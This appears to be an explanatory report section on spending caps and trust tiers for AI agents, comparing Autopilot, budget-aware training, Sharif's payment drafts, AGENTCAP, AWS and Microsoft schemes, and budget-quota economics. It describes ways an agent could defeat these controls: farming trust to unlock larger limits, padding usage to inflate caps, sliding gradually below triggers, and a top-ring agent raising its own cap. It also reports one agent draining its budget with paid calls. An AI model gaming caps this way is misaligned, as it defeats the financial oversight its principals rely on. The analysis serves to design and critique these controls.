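Some of the best measurements of caps that follow demand predate today's agents. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that set memory limits for programs on Google's internal cloud. A program that went over its limit could crash, so engineers asked for far more memory than they needed. Google charged teams for the memory they reserved, whether or not they used it, but this had little effect because a crash usually hurt a team much more than paying for idle memory did.

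Autopilot set the limit from observed use. Its simpler version started with either the recent peak or a high percentile of past use, in which each reading's weight halved every 48 hours. It added a margin of 10–15% to get a recommended limit, then applied the highest recommendation from the past hour, so the limit rose quickly and fell slowly. A more complex version used machine learning to compare many such rules on each program's history and apply the one that would have worked best.

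Rzadca and colleagues compared 5,000 long-running programs (jobs) of each kind. In the table, unused memory is the average share of its limit that a job left idle. The last column is the number of days in a month on which running out of memory stopped at least five of a job's copies or a seventh of them, whichever was more.

| Who set the limit | Unused memory | Days with serious failures |
|---|---|---|
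| Engineers, with strict enforcement | 60% | 807 |
| Engineers, with lenient enforcement | 46% | 994 |
| Autopilot, simpler version | 31% | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | 98 |

With a fixed cap, the principal usually has to accept more of one error to reduce the other. Autopilot reduced both because it kept adjusting the limits. Engineers changed the limits on 10,000 jobs only 334 times in a month, while Autopilot changed them a few hundred times as often per job.

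The jobs in the table weren't assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A second sample partly addresses this by comparing the same 500 jobs before and after they switched to Autopilot. Their unused memory fell from 75% to 20% of the limit. Summed across the jobs, the number of days with at least one memory failure fell from 348 in the month before the switch to 48 afterwards. The sample includes only successful switches, though Rzadca and colleagues report that most succeeded.

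An example from the Autopilot paper shows both the appeal and the danger of this method. A new version of a program had a memory leak, a bug that makes a program use more and more memory. The program began to crash at about 17:30, and an engineer didn't manage to raise its memory limit until 19:30. Autopilot would probably have raised the limit automatically, giving the staff time to find the bug and go back to the old version, but it would have done so by treating the leak as if the program needed more memory. This does little harm with memory, because the machine gets it back when the program restarts, but a company can't recover the money that an agent stuck in a loop spends as its cap rises.

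### Agents that know their budget

If agents could plan within a budget, their principals might need flexible caps less often. Telling the agent how much of its budget is left seems to help. Li and colleagues added the number of tokens used and remaining to every tool result on two of their construction tasks. The share of runs that ended at the cap fell from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16. Before the change, four runs hit the cap with a finished, correct model already saved, and afterwards none did. The share of runs that passed rose from 14 of 24 to 12 of 16, but that increase could easily be chance.

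Knowing the remaining budget doesn't always keep an agent from exhausting it. The agents in Sonthalia and colleagues' study could check theirs at any time. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that made thousands of paid calls and soon used up the rest.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes training two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to carry out requests in simulated apps within a budget of steps, tokens or calls to other software. Before each step, the agent was told its total and remaining budget. Most of the training methods reduced the reward or applied a penalty when the agent overspent.

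Before this training, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one completed 19%. The better training methods improved both success within the budget and the share of runs that stayed within it, including at budget sizes that the agents hadn't seen in training. The trained agents also made more calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. An agent that had learned only to complete tasks made about one call per step whatever its budget.

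Training therefore reduces how often a tight cap ruins a run, but it doesn't make every task fit within the cap. When Lamb and colleagues counted all successes, including those over budget, agents that spent more generally solved more tasks. Too strong a penalty also lowered success within budget. Punishing any overspending with a fixed negative reward generally kept agents within budget best, but success within budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. For a milder method that gave no reward when an agent overspent, the gap was 3.3 points. No method kept every run within its budget, so the principal would still need an outside limit. Lamb and colleagues didn't compare fixed caps with flexible ones, so it is still unknown how far this training could replace a flexible cap.

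### What the signal must measure

Autopilot's designers tested new rules by replaying records of past memory use. They didn't adjust those records for the new limits, so they assumed that a program's memory use doesn't depend much on its limit. This is reasonable for most programs, because a program that needs two gigabytes doesn't start using three when its limit goes up.

In Lamb and colleagues' study, by contrast, agents generally used more tokens and steps when they were told they had a larger budget, most clearly on hard tasks. Some of this extra use led to more successes. But because an agent's use partly reflects its cap, a rule that sets the next cap from past use is partly basing it on the previous cap.

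A cap that follows demand works only if its signal measures how much the work requires rather than how much the agent tries to use. A frozen forecast comes closest to meeting this condition, provided that the runs behind it weren't padded, and a rule that raises the cap whenever the agent reaches it comes least close. If an agent deliberately pads its usage, the signal no longer measures the work. The signal could also fail with an honest agent if higher limits encourage spending, as they may when a bank raises a credit card limit because the customer has borrowed more. For the purchasing agent, the company would do better to base the cap on its staffing plan or stock records, which the agent doesn't write, than on the agent's orders.

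## The case for caps that follow track record

Supporters of caps that follow track record argue that a fixed cap makes no use of what the principal learns from watching the agent work. On the first day, a company knows little about its purchasing agent and has good reason to limit it to $1,000 a month. After two years of correct orders, the company knows much more, but the fixed cap is still $1,000.

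### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an agent has made $n$ payments and none of them was bad. If every payment has the same independent chance of going wrong, the company can be 95% confident that this chance is below about $3/n$. Suppose also that a bad payment loses the whole amount, and that the company will accept an expected loss of at most $5 per payment. The largest payment it should allow is then

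$$c = \frac{5}{3/n} = \frac{5n}{3}$$

The limit would be $100 after 60 clean payments and $1,000 after 600. A limit of $50,000 would take 30,000 clean payments. The calculation supports raising the limit as the record grows, but only in proportion. It holds only if the agent behaves the same way under a higher limit, and an agent that behaves well just to earn that limit won't.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for how people and agents should hand work to one another. It defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as one principal's belief that the agent will do a particular task as intended. A principal may still not trust an agent with an excellent reputation enough to give it a risky job.

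Tomašev and colleagues describe graduated authority, in which agents with little trust face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of each transaction, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. This saves money on supervision, because a principal can check a trusted agent's work less often. It should also improve conduct, because they expect reputation to become a valuable asset, and an agent that damaged its own would earn less in future.

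The incentive works best in an open market, where a developer sells the agent's services to many customers and loses income if the agent's reputation suffers. A purchasing agent that works for one company has no customers to lose, though its record still helps the company predict what it will do. The prospect of a lower cap deters such an agent from misconduct only if its training has made it respond to future limits, which would also give it a reason to behave well until it earns a higher cap and then misuse it.

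Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. One of their remedies is to replace a single reputation score with a set of signed credentials, each for a particular kind of work, so that a record of translating legal documents counts only towards similar translation. Another is to grade how the agent worked as well as the result. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, they want the system to immediately cancel its active permissions and any it has passed on to other agents. In areas such as healthcare, they would grant access only for the immediate task, with a person's approval where appropriate, however good the agent's reputation is.

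### Dollar limits for each level of trust

Unlike Tomašev and colleagues, Sharif (2026) puts figures on these ideas, in an Internet-Draft dated August 26 and titled *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions*. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, but anyone can submit one. The IETF lists this one as an individual submission and has not endorsed it. Sharif's company, CyberSecAI, has a commercial interest in the proposal, because the draft names the company's AgentPass service as the authority that would keep the scores.

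The score runs from 0 to 100 and has five equally weighted parts, each of which also runs from 0 to 100:

- whether someone has verified the agent's code against its specification ($A$)
- the share of past payments that went through without a dispute, reversal or anomaly ($S$)
- how consistent its payments are in amount, recipient and timing ($C$)
- how long it has been active ($T$)
- how few anomalies it has had, weighted by severity ($H$)

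The full score is

$$\text{score} = 0.2\,(A + S + C + T + H) + b - d$$

cut off at 0 and 100. Here $b$ is a bonus between −30 and +30 that changes with each payment, and $d$ is a penalty of 10 to 30 points for an agent that has been inactive for a month or more. The score determines the agent's level, and the level determines its caps.

| Level | Score | Most per payment | Most per day | Shortest wait before the next level |
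|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | None |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | 7 days |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 14 days |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 30 days |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | No higher level |

A successful payment adds half a point to the bonus. Mistakes cost much more, as the last column of this table shows.

| Event | Points lost | Good payments needed to make it up |
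|---|---|---|
| Attempted payment over the limit | 2 | 4 |
| Anomaly | 5 | 10 |
| Failed identity check | 10 | 20 |
| Probing, meaning repeated payments near the limit | 15 | 30 |
| Three or more anomalies at once | 20 | 40 |

Payments between a developer's own agents earn no bonus, so the developer can't raise the agents' scores by having them pay each other. A separate daily limit covers all of a developer's agents together. Without it, a hundred new agents capped at $50 a day each could spend $5,000 a day.

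### The fastest climb

An agent needs 60 good payments to earn the full 30-point bonus. The waits add up to 51 days (7 + 14 + 30), so an agent could reach the top level in that time by making just over one payment a day.

The score is a weaker barrier than the waits. With the full 30-point bonus, an agent needs to average only 50 across the five parts to reach 80. An agent with unverified code and no credit for time would total 90 if it scored 100 on the other three parts (an average of 60, plus the bonus). The bonus stops growing after 60 payments, so an agent with 6,000 clean payments gets the same bonus as one with 60.

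Sharif lists the main risk, "long-horizon trust farming", among the dangers the draft doesn't fully prevent. Sharif writes that a patient adversary could reach L4 after operating legitimately for "60+ days", slightly longer than the waits require. To counter this, Sharif relies on the L4 limits, on "enhanced auditing", which the draft doesn't define, and on the possibility that two months of legitimate operation would cost more than the fraud would bring in.

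The cost argument is weak because the draft sets no minimum size for a payment that earns the bonus. Sixty $1 purchases would cost $60, and the agent might need what it bought anyway. It could then spend $200,000 in a day at L4. Its first large payment would count as an anomaly, but the draft requires immediate blocking only for probing, so the payment could go through with a five-point deduction.

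Sharif's estimates of exposure also assume that someone detects the abuse within a day. If nobody checks between Friday evening and Monday morning, an L4 agent can spend its daily limit three times, for a total of $600,000. The step from L3 to L4 multiplies the daily limit by 40, whereas the two earlier steps each multiply it by ten. Thirty more days of good conduct at $5,000 a day is weak evidence for an increase that large.

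In June, Sharif proposed a much slower promotion schedule in *ATTP* (2026), a draft that covers other agent actions as well as payments. It has the same dollar limits but requires at least 1, 7, 30 and 90 days at successive levels, or 128 days in all. The agent must also complete at least 625 successful actions in total. To reach L4, it needs 90 days without an anomaly and a person's explicit approval. After each promotion, the old limits should stay in force for another 24 hours. Sharif wrote in June that *ATTP* replaced the March version of the payment draft, but revised the payment draft in August and kept its shorter waits.

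### When growth looks like fraud

Two patterns that the August draft treats as suspicious are also common in a growing business. The draft counts a payment of more than five times the agent's past average as an anomaly, and it counts three or more payments within an hour, each above 85% of the limit, as probing.

Suppose the purchasing agent is at L3 with a score of 62, and its orders average $60. The company hires someone and tells the agent to buy a $600 printer. The purchase goes through because it is under the $1,000 limit, but the agent loses five points because the price is ten times its average. Its score falls to about 57, which puts it back at L2. It can now spend only $100 per payment and must wait at least 14 days to return to L3. If it tries to place a $150 order in the meantime, it loses another two points. Under the draft, the company cannot vouch for an unusual purchase beforehand.

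The probing rule causes a similar problem at L2. If new staff need more supplies and the agent places three $90 orders in an hour, it loses 15 points and the system must block it. Google Cloud's quota adjuster treats use near the limit as a sign of demand and raises the limit, while Sharif's rule treats it as a sign that someone is testing how much they can get away with. Either interpretation can be correct, and the payments alone aren't enough to tell which.

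Even a promotion may not help much at first. An agent promoted from L2 to L3 has never made a payment above $100, so its average is at most $100 and any payment above $500 counts as an anomaly. It can't use the top half of its new limit without losing points. An agent newly promoted to L4 has an average of at most $1,000, so it loses points for any payment above $5,000, which covers the top nine-tenths of its limit. This slows down a trust farmer, and an honest agent can raise its average by gradually making larger payments, but a company's needs don't always grow gradually.

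*ATTP* replaces the fivefold rule with a statistical one that flags any payment more than three standard deviations from the agent's average. This is stricter for agents with regular habits. If orders average $60 with a standard deviation of $10, an order of $95 is an anomaly. Now consider the requirement of no anomalies over at least 500 actions before L4. If the sizes of an honest agent's payments followed a normal distribution, about one in 740 would be high enough to trigger the rule. The chance of at least one such payment in 500 is

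$$1 - (1 - 0.00135)^{500} \approx 0.49$$

About half of honest agents would therefore miss the promotion by chance alone. Real purchases usually include a few very large ones, so the true share could well be higher.

### Slow gain and fast loss

In all of these schemes, agents lose trust faster than they gain it, because wrongly lowering a good agent's cap mostly delays orders, while leaving a bad agent's cap high can lose money permanently.

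*AGENTCAP* expresses this in two short formulas. The trust score $t$ lies between 0 and 1. After a normal outcome it moves up by a fraction $r$ of the remaining distance to 1, and after an anomaly it loses a fraction $d$ of its value:

$$t' = t + r(1-t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad t' = t(1-d)$$

By default, an agent's score starts at 0.8, $r$ is 0.01 and $d$ is 0.3. Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.560, 0.392 and then 0.274. After the second anomaly, the agent loses permission to change anything. After the third, the system withdraws all the agent's permissions and isolates it (sandboxing).

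Recovery is slow because each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. To get from 0.274 back to 0.8, the gap must shrink from 0.726 to 0.2, which takes

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.2/0.726)}{\ln 0.99} \approx 128.3$$

or 129 normal outcomes in practice. A sandboxed agent can't earn any of them, because the system refuses all its requests, so someone has to release it first.

The same formulas give the error rate that an agent can afford. If a share $q$ of its outcomes count as anomalies, and nobody sandboxes it, its average score in the long run is

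$$\bar{t} = \frac{r(1-q)}{r(1-q) + dq}$$

An agent with one anomaly in every 100 outcomes has an average score of about 0.77. To average 0.8, it needs 120 normal outcomes for every anomaly, compared with ten under Sharif's rules. The difference matters because *AGENTCAP*'s example policy for a bank requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, which is the score agents start with. After a single anomaly, a new agent can't send money again until it has had 79 normal outcomes.

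Refused requests also count as anomalies. The bank policy requires an agent to get permission to read the balance before it can send money, so an honest agent that tries these steps in the wrong order cannot pay anyone for some time. Honest requests do get refused. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, agents facing no attackers completed 3.1 percentage points fewer tasks under *AGENTCAP* with GPT-4o and 7.2 points fewer with GPT-5.4.

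The scheme's harshness depends heavily on its settings. Across 23 combinations of settings, the scheme sandboxed the agent after as few as one anomaly and as many as ten. Each trial included a legitimate request that always went through, but that is little evidence about how often an honest agent would lose its authority over months of work.

### Tiers that control tools instead of money

*AGENTCAP*'s bank policy sets a strict threshold for sending money but doesn't limit the amount. Its "budget" of one is a number of calls, so an approved agent can make one transfer of any size within 30 seconds, to a recipient supported by a trusted source. Many trust schemes have this gap because their designers focused mainly on which actions agents may take.

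AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes four tiers based on a score from 0 to 100, calculated from an agent's last 50 actions. Every agent starts in the lowest tier, where it can only read and list information. In the second tier it can also write data, but risky actions need human approval. In the third it can execute and modify, while people review anomalies. In the top tier it has full access, and people audit its work afterwards. No tier has a spending limit, even though AWS mentions refunds among the tasks agents now perform.

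The score combines accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each), and efficiency (15%). An agent with no points for safety and full marks for everything else would score 80, enough for the third tier, which AWS calls "Trusted". AWS prevents this by setting a separate minimum for safety and immediately moving down any agent that falls below it, whatever its total score. Sharif's formula has no such minimum, so an agent with the worst possible anomaly history could have a perfect total if it scored 100 on the other four parts and had since rebuilt its bonus.

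To move up a tier on AWS, an agent must keep its score above the threshold for the whole 50-action window. The threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier, while demotion happens at the bottom. For example, the third tier starts at 71, but an agent needs 76 to enter it. This gap keeps agents from moving back and forth between tiers whenever their scores change by a point or two. AWS counts actions and sets no minimum number of days, so a busy agent could complete its 50 actions in an hour. That may be enough to judge its accuracy, but it gives staff little time to notice a problem that shows up later, such as a disputed purchase.

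AWS also makes it harder for an agent to build a record from easy work, the weakness Tomašev and colleagues identified. The system mixes artificial test cases whose correct handling is known into a small share of the agent's real traffic. If operators reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score can't exceed 70. When one agent delegates to another, the lowest tier in the chain applies, so an agent can't gain authority by working through a more trusted one.

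Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit comes closer to a resource cap. The company's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a trust score from 0 to 1,000, and mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, explains how the toolkit places each agent in one of four "rings". New agents start in Ring 3, where they can only read and run code in isolation, and they gain access to the other three rings at scores of 400, 700 and 900. Each ring has its own limits on running time, memory, processor use and the rate of requests. Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* lists a "token bucket" (an allowance of requests that refills over time) for each ring. These caps affect costs, but none of them is set in dollars.

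An agent's score in the toolkit falls if it goes without positive signals for a while. Sharif's inactivity penalty protects less because it disappears as soon as the agent becomes active again. If someone hijacks an agent that has been idle for three months, its first activity restores the 30 points. But in the toolkit, an agent in Ring 0, with a score of at least 900, can change the policies, so it could raise its own cap unless its owner keeps the spending limit outside them.

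| Scheme | What the levels control | How an agent moves up | How it moves down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif's August draft | Dollars per payment and per day | A higher score and a minimum wait | Its score falls below the level's range |
| *ATTP* | The same dollar limits | Longer waits, minimum numbers of actions, and a person's approval for L4 | At once, and from L4 to L2 after a critical anomaly |
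| AWS | Tools and human approvals | A high score throughout 50 actions | At once, if its score or safety falls too low or the system detects a hijacking attempt |
| Microsoft | Tools, computing resources and request rates | A score of 400, 700 or 900 | Its score falls, including through inactivity |
| *AGENTCAP* | Permission for each action and the number of calls | 1% of the remaining gap per normal outcome | 30% of its score per anomaly |

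A principal could attach dollar limits to any of these levels, but the evidence behind a level may have little to do with spending. For example, an agent's record of reading 50 files correctly is little evidence that it will spend money well.

### When trust falls slowly

A rule that reacts to sudden trouble can miss trouble that builds up gradually. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, measured this in a simulation. They calculated an agent's "readiness" from its trust $T$, stability $S$ and risk $R$:

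$$g = 0.5\,T + 0.3\,S - 0.2\,R$$

Readiness corresponds to one of six levels of authority. The tested rule moves an agent up one level after three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the top of its current level. If readiness drops by more than 0.10 between two readings, the agent falls at once to the level that matches its new readiness. This rule was compared with a symmetric one, which requires three consecutive readings to move an agent up or down.

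The simulation generated 100 histories of 100 intervals each, in which conditions worsened at interval 40 and began to improve at interval 60. When the decline was sudden, the fast-loss rule cut authority immediately, and the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. The fast-loss rule also gave the first promotion an average of 10.72 intervals after recovery began, compared with 17.14 for the symmetric rule. Both rules use the same test for promotion, so the difference probably arises because agents under the fast-loss rule had fallen further and had a lower threshold to reach. An earlier first promotion doesn't mean that agents got back to their old level sooner.

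Shihab and colleagues then spread the same decline over several intervals. They counted how many of the 20 intervals between decline and recovery an agent spent with more authority than its readiness justified.

| Length of the decline | Fast-loss rule | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.81 | 9.79 |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 |
| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 |

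When the decline was spread over 10 or 20 intervals, the fast-loss rule never lowered an agent's level, because no single drop exceeded 0.10. Similarly, the purchasing agent could pad its orders a little more each month and keep its cap, because no month would look much worse than the one before.

Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that lowers an agent's authority whenever its readiness is too low, however slowly it fell, but they haven't tested it. AWS's pattern already has both kinds of trigger. It moves an agent down after a detected hijacking attempt and also when the agent's score falls below its tier's minimum. Sharif's levels also follow the current score, so a gradual decline would eventually lower them if the score reflects it.

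The simulation used no real agent and attached no money or permissions to its levels, so it can't show how much any of these rules would save. It does show how the rule itself behaves, and the failure under slow decline can be deduced from the rule as well as measured. Shihab and colleagues also summarise an earlier analysis, which found that two agents with identical trust, stability and risk could hold levels 0 and 3 solely because their histories differed. A principal therefore can't assume that an agent with a high level is doing well now.

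### Trust and need

A good record is a reason to trust an agent to spend properly, but it doesn't show that the agent needs more money. If a company raises its purchasing agent's cap from $1,000 to $2,000 after six clean months but still needs only $600 of supplies a month, the increase doubles the amount the agent could misspend without helping it buy anything the company needs.

The company could require both trust and need. The clean record would allow the finance director to approve up to $2,000, but the cap would stay at $1,000 until the staffing plan showed that the work had grown. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a framework with a similar combination, in which agents rise from "Intern" to "Principal" by passing five gates. These include business value as well as performance, security and incident record.

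This arrangement would also solve the printer problem. If the company has approved a larger purchase in advance, the system can leave it out of the anomaly count, so it doesn't hurt the agent's record. An agent that builds trust in order to exploit it, or a criminal who buys an account with a good reputation, would gain less because good conduct alone would no longer raise the cap.

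## The case for flexible shares inside a fixed total

A company with several agents has to decide how much they may spend altogether and how much each one gets. It can set a total that the agents can't change and adjust only the shares according to need. If three agents share $3,000 a month, for example, the purchasing agent can spend more in a busy month without raising the most the company can lose.

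A fixed total limits the damage from exaggerated requests but doesn't prevent them. If the purchasing agent can get a bigger share just by asking, the other two may not get enough. Economists have studied this problem for decades, usually among employees or company divisions, and have found that a well-designed budget can remove the reason to exaggerate.

### Twenty large tasks in a hundred

Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks a month, of which about 20 are large, and only the agent can tell which ones. The company grants $50 to each task the agent labels large and $10 to each one it labels small. The bigger grant is worth 8 points to the agent on a task that is actually large and 1 point on a small one.

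If the company accepts every label, the agent does best by labeling all 100 tasks as large, which earns it $20 \times 8 + 80 \times 1 = 240$ points and makes the company spend $5,000. Now suppose the agent must label exactly 20 tasks as large. With truthful labels, it gets 160 points. Each false label now takes the place of a true one, so moving one label from a large task to a small one loses 8 points and gains 1, leaving the agent with 153. The company spends $1,800 whichever tasks the agent picks.

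In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) proved a general version of this result. One of their examples is a vote between two people who may each care mildly or strongly about the outcome. In a single vote, both would always claim to care strongly. If they vote on two issues and may claim a strong preference on only one, they have to reveal which issue matters more to them.

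In the general version, $K$ similar decisions come up together, and each participant has preference $v$ with probability $P(v)$. Each participant must report $v$ on $K \times P(v)$ of the decisions, rounded if necessary. As $K$ grows, the share of false reports shrinks towards zero. Anyone who reports as truthfully as the quota allows does about as well as if everyone's preferences were known, whatever the other participants do. Groups also gain almost nothing by coordinating their lies, which matters if several agents share a pool.

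The number of decisions has to be large because the quota forces some false labels. If each of 100 tasks has an independent 20% chance of being large, the number of large tasks has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 4$. Under a quota of 20, an agent with 24 large tasks has to label four of them small. On average, the quota makes about three of the 100 labels false. With 10,000 tasks, the average is about 32 false labels, or 0.3%.

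The agent and the company must also agree on where extra money does the most good. *Linking Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) uses the example of a manager who decides which of an employee's projects get computing time. It shows that with many projects, a quota achieves the manager's aim only if the employee can't gain by swapping labels between projects. An agent that gained more from padding small tasks than from finishing large ones would swap as many labels as it could, and the quota would make things worse.

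*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the original theorem, which said that participants would lie only as often as the quota forced them to. The paper gives a counterexample with three possible preferences. In terms of task sizes, an agent has two large tasks and one medium one, but must label one large, one medium and one small. One lie would meet the quota if the agent called the second large task small. But if a small grant is useless for a large task, the agent may prefer to tell two lies, calling the large task medium and the medium task small. In the corrected theorem, the number of lies can reach the forced minimum multiplied by one less than the number of categories. The share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows, and the original limit holds when there are only two categories.

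### When the quota is wrong

Real tasks are often related. If the company starts a big software migration, 60 of the month's 100 tasks might be large, and a quota of 20 would force the agent to mislabel 40 of them. The company may also not know the usual share of large tasks.

Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no refinement of the quota fully solves this second problem. If the company allows anything from 15 to 25 large labels, an agent that wants more money uses all 25. If the company estimates the right quota from a trial batch in which labels don't affect funding, the agent can exaggerate in the trial to get a higher quota later. The company wouldn't need to know the distribution if it could charge the agent for each large label, but that doesn't work when the agent spends only the company's money.

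The damage from a wrong quota is at least limited. If $q$ is the quota as a share of all tasks, $\pi$ is the true share of large tasks, and there are two labels, the share of tasks that get the wrong grant is at most about

$$|\pi - q|$$

when the batch is large. With a quota of 20% and a true share of 30%, that is one task in ten. With three sizes, the limit is twice the corresponding error in the distribution. Ball and Kattwinkel show that no more complicated scheme can guarantee a smaller error.

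Audits can replace some of the missing knowledge. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) models a planner who repeatedly gives a resource to one of several agents without knowing how much they usually value it. The planner can check afterwards how much the winner valued the resource but can't take it back or impose a fine, so an agent that exaggerates loses only through how the planner treats it in later rounds. The planner audits selectively, and the upper bound on the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it is about twice as high for a million rounds as for a thousand. However, the bound also grows with the cube of the number of agents, which is 125,000 for a fleet of 50, so it may guarantee little to a large fleet over a few thousand rounds.

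Dai and colleagues also warn against estimating the distribution from past requests, because the agents may have exaggerated those too. Padded runs can inflate a forecast of task size in the same way.

Another difficulty is that an agent usually has to label today's task without knowing tomorrow's, whereas Jackson and Sonnenschein's participants see all their decisions before reporting. Guo and Hörner (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, worked out the best rule for this case when the principal can't check the agent's needs even afterwards. The agent starts with a right to a certain number of units, "no questions asked", and each unit it takes reduces that number by one. The rule works well at first, but eventually the agent either receives a unit in every round or never receives one again, whatever it needs. Results are worse when needs persist, as they would for a purchasing agent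 whose busy months come in runs.

### A spending account and an audit

In *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, Malenko (2018) also studies needs that arrive over time, but lets the principal check them before paying. A division manager finds investment projects at random moments, and only she can see how good each one is. She enjoys running a large division, so every dollar invested gives her a private benefit, even if the project is poor. Headquarters can audit a project to learn its quality, at a fixed cost per audit.

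In the basic version of the model, headquarters does best by giving her a spending account that grows over time and setting a threshold for large projects. She pays for projects below the threshold from the account, without asking anyone. When she thinks a project deserves more than the threshold, she passes it to headquarters, which audits it. If the audit confirms her claim, headquarters pays the whole cost and takes nothing from her account. If it doesn't, she loses the entire balance.

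Suppose the account holds $3,000 and the threshold is $1,000. The manager could pad a $300 project to $500, but the extra $200 would come out of her own future projects. She could claim that a $600 project deserves $1,200, but the audit would expose her and empty the account. If she split a $1,500 project into two $750 parts to avoid an audit, she would pay for it from her own account, when headquarters would have funded it separately. Unlike many approval thresholds, which encourage people to split purchases, this one gives a manager with a genuine large project a reason to submit it whole.

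The threat to future projects doesn't work if the manager is impatient, so the account has to reward waiting. If she values $100 now as much as $112 next year, $100 left in the account must grow to about $112 by then. She then has no reason to rush into a poor project and is willing to divide the money between present and future projects as headquarters would. The account can grow more slowly if she also expects headquarters to pay for some large projects.

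Headquarters could audit every project, but an audit costs the same for a $50 project as for a $5,000 one. Paying for a small project from the account barely limits what the manager can fund later, while paying for a large one would leave her unable to fund good projects for some time. An audit is therefore worthwhile for a large project, even if the account could cover the project's cost.

Malenko cites a survey of 115 firms, 97% of which required central approval for investments above a threshold. Divisions made about 40% of capital spending without such approval. The survey is evidence that firms commonly use this structure, but not that it makes managers honest.

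An audit of an agent's request will often be imperfect, because a reviewer may not be able to tell how many tokens a hard problem needs. Malenko finds that when audits sometimes miss the truth, the manager should pay part of the cost of some larger projects from her account. In another version of the model, headquarters can't audit but sometimes sees whether a project succeeded. It adds money to the account after a visible success and takes money away otherwise, which makes the account partly a cap tied to the manager's record.

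Malenko's arrangement doesn't fix the total, because headquarters pays for every large project that passes an audit. A company that wants a firm ceiling could pay for audited projects from a reserve shared by all its agents, for example $10,000 a quarter. Once the reserve ran out, the company would have to refuse or postpone some genuine large projects.

### Carrying money forward

Unspent money in Malenko's account stays available, but whatever is left under an ordinary monthly cap expires at the end of the month, so anyone who values extra spending has a reason to use it up. *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending* (Siemroth, 2023) cites a survey of US Department of Defense staff responsible for spending, 95% of whom said year-end spending had an efficiency problem. On average, they estimated 32% of it went to low-priority items or was at least partly wasted. Siemroth also cites research by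 Liebman and Mahoney, who found that US federal IT purchases in the last week of the year were of lower quality than usual, and that allowing unspent money to be carried over reduced the year-end surge.

Siemroth's model has two periods. If $b$ is the regular budget, $s_1$ is spending in the first period and $r$ is the share of unspent money that the agent may keep, the second budget is

$$b_2 = b + r(b - s_1)$$

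A needed dollar is worth 1 to the agent and a wasted dollar is worth $\alpha$, which is less than 1. Suppose the need in each period is equally likely to be anything between zero and $u$. Without audits, an agent with money left over saves until the value of wasting another dollar now equals the expected value of keeping it:

$$\alpha = r\left(1 - \frac{b_2}{u}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the chance that the second budget will be too small to cover the need.

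Take a monthly budget of $600, needs of up to $1,000 and an $\alpha$ of 0.1. If the need in the first month turns out to be $100, the formulas give these results:

| Share carried over | Saved in month 1 | Wasted in month 1 | Budget in month 2 | Average waste in month 2 | Average need met in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500 | $600 | $180 | $420 |
| Half | $400 | $100 | $800 | $320 | $480 |
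| All | $300 | $200 | $900 | $405 | $495 |

The agent saves more when it can keep only half of its unspent money, because it needs to put aside more to have enough next month. Total waste averages $420, compared with $605 under full carry-over and $680 under none. Waste is high in the second month because the model ends there and the agent has no reason to save again. Siemroth finds that partial carry-over can be the best rule when the agent benefits little from waste and money and audits are expensive for the principal.

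Carry-over also changes which spending to audit. Without it, the principal should generally check the largest amounts. If carry-over leads agents with low needs to save, an agent that spends its whole budget probably needed it, and audits may work better on mid-sized amounts.

The model assumes the principal already knows how needs vary and so doesn't cut the budget after a quiet month. A cap that falls when use falls would undermine carry-over, because an agent that saved $400 this month might get a lower cap next month. A company that wants its agents to save should therefore not base their regular budget on their recent spending.

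Full carry-over doesn't change the most an agent can spend over a year, but it lets the agent spend it all at once. If the purchasing agent spends $600 of its $1,000 every month, it will have $5,800 available in the thirteenth month. If only half of the unspent money carries over, its monthly budget never exceeds $1,400.

### Fifty agents under one ceiling

Small changes to each agent's cap can add up to a large change for the company. Suppose it runs 50 agents, each with a cap of $1,000 a month and an average need of $600.

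| Arrangement | Limit for one agent | Most the fleet can spend in a month | Most in an unchecked quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fixed caps | $1,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Every cap doubles | $2,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Every cap doubles, with a fleet ceiling of $40,000 | $2,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |

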